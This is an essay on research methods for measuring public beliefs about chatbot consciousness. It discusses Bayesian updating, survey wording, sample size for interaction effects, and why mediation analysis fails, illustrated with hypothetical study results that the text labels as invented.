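- If it doesn't, how likely is it to write the same thing?
- After they read it, how likely is it that this chatbot has subjective experience?

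The first three answers imply what the last one should be. Here are four invented respondents:

| | Belief before | Likelihood of the sentence with experience | Likelihood without experience | Implied belief after | Actual belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Ben | 5% | 80% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Carla | 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| Dev | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

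Ana treats the sentence as evidence and changes her mind by the right amount. Ben thinks a chatbot would write it either way, but his belief still triples. The sentence may have given him an impression of sadness that affected his answer. Carla considers the sentence evidence but barely changes her answer, perhaps to stay consistent with the number she gave a few minutes earlier. Dev started at zero, so no sign could raise his belief.

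An ordinary before-and-after survey would treat Ana and Ben as nearly the same, and Carla and Dev as people whom the sentence didn't impress.

Ben may also have responded to something else in the conversation, such as a good joke. To check, researchers could give a randomly chosen group the same conversation without the sentence. If people in this group who gave the same first three answers as Ben also raised their estimates to about 15%, the sentence probably wasn't responsible.

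Researchers need to calculate the implied belief separately for each person. Suppose one respondent in ten starts with a 50% belief that a chatbot has experience and the rest start at zero, so the average is 5%. A sign that is four times as likely if the chatbot has experience as if it doesn't should raise the 50% to 80% and leave the others at zero, so the average should rise to 8%. Applying the same calculation to the 5% average would give 17%, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that people had updated too little.

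Rounding also distorts small starting probabilities. A person who thinks the chance is 2% may write 5% because it is a rounder number. The same sign should raise 2% to about 8% and 5% to about 17%, so a rounding error of three points grows to almost ten. Letting people answer "1 in 50" or "1 in 1,000" would help.

The order of the questions may matter too. People who estimate the two likelihoods before reading the conversation may think about it more carefully than they would at home, while those who estimate them afterwards may choose numbers that justify their new belief. Randomising the order would show how much it matters.

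The two likelihoods would also help explain why a lesson about chatbots changes people's beliefs. Someone who learns that developers trained a chatbot to sound warm might raise their estimate of how likely it is to say "I feel sad" if it experiences nothing, from 20% to 80%. If belief falls but the likelihoods stay the same, people may just have adopted the researcher's scepticism.

Researchers should ask the same questions about a chatbot that writes "I have no feelings". A respondent who dismisses a claim of feelings because of training but trusts a denial is applying the gaming problem to only one of them. Comparing the changes in percentage points would be misleading, however, because a probability of 5% has much less room to fall than to rise. From that starting point, a claim that is four times likelier if the chatbot has experience adds 12 points, while an equally strong denial, four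 times likelier if it doesn't, subtracts less than 4.

### Therapists, judges and authors

Dreksler and colleagues asked a related question in their 2024 survey. They listed 13 tasks and asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to do each one at least as well as a skilled person. These are the shares who said yes for eight of them:

| Task | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
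| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that deeply resonates with you | 51% | 30% |
| Develop an important new scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Pass for a human in an online chat | 31% | 21% |
| Write a best-selling novel | 26% | 16% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to be a skilled therapist, a skilled judge or the author of a profound book. There was no task for which a majority of AI researchers thought this.

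The public's answers seem to depend more on how emotional a task is than on how difficult it is. More than twice as many people thought experience was necessary to write a book that makes you empathise deeply with its characters as to write a best-seller, and considerably fewer thought it was necessary for science than for therapy. Some may have meant that a machine without feelings couldn't do a therapist's job, and others that it wouldn't count as a real therapist however much it helped, because a therapist ought to care.

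Taken literally, "requires" means that any machine that is a skilled therapist must have experience, so anyone who started above 0% should go to 100% on learning of such a machine. In practice, many people would probably decide instead that the job doesn't require experience. Researchers could test this by describing a chatbot that matches skilled therapists and then asking both questions again.

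Dreksler and colleagues also asked the public and AI researchers to imagine that developers create an AI with subjective experience, and to estimate how likely it is that we would be able to tell. The median estimate was 60% in both groups, but estimates varied widely. A quarter of the researchers said 30% or less, and a quarter said 80% or more.

That question leaves out how often people would see experience in an AI that has none, which one also needs to know to judge a test for experience. If people would recognise 60% of the AIs that have experience and wrongly pick out 15% of those that don't, their verdict that an AI has experience would be four times as likely for an AI that does, and it would raise a 5% estimate to 17%. If they would wrongly pick out 60%, their verdict would leave the estimate at 5%. A future survey should ask both about AIs that have experience and about AIs that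 don't.

When Dreksler and colleagues asked what matters for deciding whether an AI has subjective experience, 48% of the public and 34% of the researchers rated what the AI says about itself as very or extremely important. In the same two groups, 78% and 77% gave that rating to technical AI experts.

### Finding out what people meant

Numerical answers don't show what respondents had in mind, so researchers also need to ask for reasons. Dreksler and colleagues asked people what tasks, behaviours or achievements would be most likely to convince them that an AI has subjective experience. Respondents whom nothing could convince were asked to say what would be good evidence. Future surveys could put both questions to everyone, because people may be convinced by things they don't consider good evidence. For example, someone might say that a crying robot would convince them, while knowing that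 anyone could build one.

In an experiment, researchers could sort people's reasons by whether they mention the chatbot's words, its abilities, how it works or a general conviction about machines. The sorters shouldn't know which version each respondent saw. People can make up reasons afterwards, but researchers can check them against the results. If respondents say that the words "I feel sad" changed their minds, but beliefs rose just as much in the group that never saw those words, their explanation is probably wrong.

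Survey researchers also use cognitive interviews, in which people answer a draft question aloud and then explain how they understood it. Such interviews could help explain a puzzling result from Dreksler and colleagues. Before explaining subjective experience in detail, they asked people which of eight capacities consciousness requires. Among the public, 88% chose self-awareness but only 51% chose subjective experience, which is what many philosophers take "consciousness" to mean. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that people may use the word differently from philosophers, that the short definition may have been unclear, or that respondents may not have thought about it carefully. An interviewer could help distinguish these possibilities by asking people to explain "subjective experience" in their own words and give an example of something that lacks it.

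Interviews would be especially important for the questions about likelihood, which are easy to reverse. A respondent asked how likely a chatbot with experiences is to write "I feel sad" may instead answer how likely a chatbot that writes it is to have experiences. These likelihoods can be very different, just as nearly all professional basketball players are tall although hardly any tall people play basketball professionally. If several interviewees reverse a question, it needs rewriting.

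An interviewer could also check whether an answer expresses a belief. Peters points out that people may accept that a chatbot is conscious as a precaution, because they think wrongly ignoring its suffering would be worse than wrongly protecting it. They might tick "yes" while thinking the chatbot is very unlikely to be conscious. The interviewer could ask whether they would give the same answer if being wrong would do no harm.

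Thinking aloud may change people's answers, so researchers should interview a separate group before the main survey. Twenty interviews could reveal the worst misunderstandings of the questions before a thousand people take the survey, though they wouldn't show how common each one is.

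## A combined study, worked through

Once researchers have used interviews to catch the worst misunderstandings, they could combine several of these designs in one experiment. The study described here is a hypothetical example with invented results.

In the combined study, 1,400 adults each read a short text and then a conversation between a user and a chatbot. A random half get an expressive transcript, in which the chatbot writes sentences such as "I feel sad about that". The rest get a plain transcript of the same length, with the same facts and advice. The expressive chatbot doesn't reflect on its own thinking. Self-reflection and emotion were both associated with higher ratings in the Korean survey, so adding both to the transcript wouldn't show which one mattered.

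Separately, a random half of the sample read this explanation before the transcript: "Developers can train a chatbot to write emotionally or plainly. A chatbot trained to write emotionally will do so whether or not it has feelings." The others read an equally long text about how data centres stay cool.

Everyone then answers two questions from 0 to 10, in random order: "Did the chatbot seem to have feelings?" and "Do you believe that it has feelings?" The questionnaire defines feelings as experiences that are pleasant or unpleasant, because answers to the second question might not measure belief in experience if the word were vaguer. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 75% then placed it on the "conscious" side of a five-point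 scale. Yet fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not. Many may have taken "conscious" to mean something like alert or responsive.

The last question checks understanding: "Would a chatbot trained to write emotionally do so even if it felt nothing?" It comes last so that it can't affect the ratings, and the people who read about data centres answer it too.

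### How many people the study needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings and N the total number of people. The standard error of the transcript's average effect is 2σ/√N. To find out whether the explanation changes that effect, researchers have to subtract the effect in one half of the sample from the effect in the other half, and the standard error doubles to 4σ/√N. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, derives both formulas. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors. For an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, this gives

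N = (2.8 × 2 / 0.3)² ≈ 350

and the other sample sizes follow in the same way:

| What the researchers want to detect | Size in standard deviations | People needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript's average effect | 0.3 | 350 |
| The explanation removes all of a 0.3 effect | 0.3 | 1,400 |
| The explanation removes half of a 0.3 effect | 0.15 | 5,600 |

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is realistic for an impression. In a second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people, the most humanlike version of a chatbot scored 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike on a five-point "humanlike" scale, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Ratings on the "conscious" scale did not differ significantly, so effects on belief may well be smaller.

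A study with only 350 people would have a 10% chance of detecting that the explanation halves a 0.3 effect. If it did get a significant result in the right direction, its estimate of the reduction would average about 0.5, more than the whole effect. Power this low is common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% for interactions of a typical size.

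The same paper recommends having each person take part in more than one version. If everyone read both transcripts and their two ratings correlated at .50, 350 people could replace the 1,400. But anyone who reads an emotional transcript and then a plain one can guess what the study is about, so the larger sample is worth the extra money here.

All these numbers also hold only if the transcript's effect is the same in every conversation. If it varies by 0.8 points, as in the earlier example, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, a study with 16 conversations and 350 people has 61% power instead of 80% to detect the average effect. Reaching 80% would take about 790 people.

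### The explanation removes the effect on belief

With 1,400 people, the averages might look like this:

| Text | Transcript | Seemed to have feelings | Has feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Plain | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Data centres | Expressive | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Explanation | Plain | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Explanation | Expressive | 4.3 | 1.4 |

Without the explanation, the expressive transcript adds 1.5 points to the impression and 0.9 to belief. With it, the transcript adds 1.4 points to the impression and nothing to belief. The obvious reading is that people stopped treating the emotional style as evidence but still found it moving. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* suggests this might happen because readers understand a sentence about unease by drawing on their own knowledge of unease, which an explanation of the chatbot's training doesn't take away.

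A small real study, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), points the same way. In it, 11 of 22 participants said that a chatbot called Day had its own agenda. After the researchers revealed Day's programmed strategies, all the participants revised their view of it but kept saying things like "Day wanted depth". But the study had no comparison group, and people also use "wanted" as convenient shorthand.

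In the invented table, the explanation also lowered belief by 0.6 points among people who read the plain transcript, so it made them more sceptical in general. General scepticism might account for the whole result. For example, without the explanation, 60% of the people who read the plain transcript might answer 0 on belief and 40% might answer 5, for an average of 2.0. The expressive transcript might raise the first group to 1.5 and leave the second at 5, for an average of 2.9. If the explanation makes everyone 1.5 points more sceptical, the second group falls to 3.5 with either transcript. The first group falls from 1.5 to 0 with the expressive transcript and stays at 0 with the plain one, because the scale goes no lower. Both averages are then 1.4, as in the table.

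Rohrer and Arslan (2021) warn that scales easily produce false interactions of this kind when answers bunch up at one end. They recommend statistical models that allow for the limits of the scale, for example by treating a 0 as "0 or lower". Researchers should also publish how many people gave each answer, since the averages alone don't show the problem.

Demand effects could also produce this table. A person who thinks the researchers want scepticism may understate her belief but feel free to say that the chatbot seemed sad.

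### Both effects survive

| Text | Transcript | Seemed to have feelings | Has feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Plain | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Data centres | Expressive | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Explanation | Plain | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Explanation | Expressive | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Here the transcript raises belief by 0.9 points without the explanation and by 0.8 with it. The standard error of that 0.1-point reduction is 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of 0.4 to a reduction of 0.6. The explanation of the chatbot's training may therefore have made no difference, or it may have removed as much as two thirds of the effect. With 5,600 participants and the same averages, the researchers could have ruled out a reduction of more than about 40%.

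Even a precise result could have several causes. Readers may think that a trained style and real feelings can go together. Their answers about belief may partly reflect the impression of a mind. They may also be speaking figuratively, as Peters notes of statements about chatbot consciousness in general. Or the explanation may have taught them little, so everyone answers the check question. Suppose 85% of those who read the explanation answer it correctly, but so do 55% of those who read about data centres. The explanation then informed only 30% of its readers. If people who understand the point ignore the emotional style completely, the 0.9-point effect must come from the 45% who don't understand it, at 2 points each. Informing 30% would reduce the effect by 0.6 points, and the study would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

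The researchers shouldn't deal with this by dropping everyone who fails the check. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that doing so can cause serious bias, and Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, make the same case against selecting people on anything the experiment could have affected. Attention checks are safe if they come before people see anything that differs between the groups. In an online experiment with a robot, reported in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) excluded 170 of 232 people for failing attention checks, but by their description of the procedure, people answered the first check after watching a video that already differed between the groups.

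### Neither answer responds to the transcript

| Text | Transcript | Seemed to have feelings | Has feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Plain | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Data centres | Expressive | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Explanation | Plain | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Explanation | Expressive | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With 1,400 people, these averages rule out an effect of more than about 0.4 points on the impression of a mind. They can't show whether the explanation works, because the transcript had no effect for it to remove.

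People may have skimmed the transcripts, or the expressive lines may have been too tame. Asking how emotional the chatbot's language was would test both explanations. If the plain transcript scored 3 and the expressive one 7, people noticed the difference but it didn't change how much feeling they saw. The average could also hide opposite reactions, with some readers touched and others put off. If the expressive transcript raised half of the ratings by 2 points and lowered the other half by 2, regardless of where people started, the average would stay the same but the standard deviation would rise from 2.5 to about 3.2.

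Small studies can easily seem to have this outcome. Wallkötter and colleagues found in two online experiments that people saw more mind in a small robot when its description suggested a mind (d = 0.76) and when it behaved sociably (d = 0.82). They then varied both while 99 people played a puzzle with the robot in person, and neither made a significant difference. They tentatively suggest that a real encounter offers so many other cues that each one counts for less. That may be right, but both differences were still about 0.24 standard deviations in the expected direction, and detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 540 people. The interaction was about a third of a standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.4, so the experiment couldn't show whether the description changed the effect of the behaviour.

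### Did the impression cause the belief?

In the first two outcomes, the expressive transcript raises both answers among people who didn't read the explanation. To find out whether it raised belief by raising the impression, researchers usually use mediation analysis, which measures how much of the transcript's effect on belief disappears when they compare people with equal impressions.

The method can give a badly wrong answer. Let's say the impression plays no part at all, and readers raise their belief by 0.9 points because they take the chatbot's words as evidence. People also differ in how open they are to the idea of a feeling machine, and the more open ones give higher answers to both questions. As a result, among people who read the same transcript, those who are one point higher on the impression are 0.6 points higher on belief. The transcript raises the impression by 1.5 points,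 so the analysis credits the impression with

1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 points

which is the whole effect. The true figure is zero.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the researchers assigned transcripts, not impressions. Two people might both give the chatbot a 5 for seeming to have feelings, one after reading the plain transcript and the other after reading the expressive one. The first person needed less prompting to give that rating, so she is probably more open to the idea that a chatbot has feelings. Comparing people with equal impressions therefore undoes the balance that random assignment created. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains the problem with an example about students' exam results and argues that it probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses. Belief could also influence impression.

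The transcript's effect on the impression does not show that the impression is part of the reason belief rose. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, prove that testing whether a treatment changes an intermediate outcome can neither establish nor rule out a mechanism without further assumptions. For example, the transcript might strengthen the impression only among sentimental readers and belief only among analytical ones. Both averages would rise even though nobody's impression had changed their belief.

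Researchers could try to change the impression directly, perhaps by having an actor read the chatbot's lines aloud. But a voice might also make people think the software is more advanced, which could affect belief independently of the impression. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments can't overcome some of these problems. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* proposes an approach based on experimental design, which Simonsohn describes as using several treatments that should affect the intermediate step to different degrees. In this study, the treatments could be expressive transcripts, some more moving than others. If belief rose most with the most moving transcripts, that would support the idea that the impression affects belief, provided those transcripts didn't also make stronger claims.

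### Adding a robot or a dog

A robot could speak the chatbot's lines, so the explanation and both questions would need almost no changes. Comparing the results would show whether people discount a trained style as readily when it comes from something with a body.

A dog can't say that it feels sad, but it can whimper, and its owner can train it to whimper for treats. Participants could read either an explanation of this training or a neutral text, then a description of a dog that whimpers or stays quiet. If the explanation weakened the effect on belief for both the dog and the chatbot, people would seem to be applying a general rule about trained behaviour. If it weakened the effect only for the chatbot, people wouldn't necessarily be prejudiced, since they might reasonably think that a dog trained to whimper can still be upset.

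Researchers could ask whether a dog "seemed to have feelings" in the same words they use for the chatbot. "Do you believe that it has feelings?" wouldn't work, because the dog's ratings would already be near the top of the scale. They would have to ask whether the dog was upset at that moment. They could match the wording by asking the same about the chatbot, but measurement invariance could still fail, since "upset" might suggest a racing heart in a dog and a choice of words in a chatbot. The check question would also need rewriting, because it asks whether the character or the computer system is sad, and that distinction doesn't apply to a dog.

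The comparison would also need about 5,600 people to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. It tests whether the explanation changes the effect of expressive behaviour more for a chatbot than for a dog, which means subtracting one interaction from another. That doubles the standard error again, to 8σ/√N.
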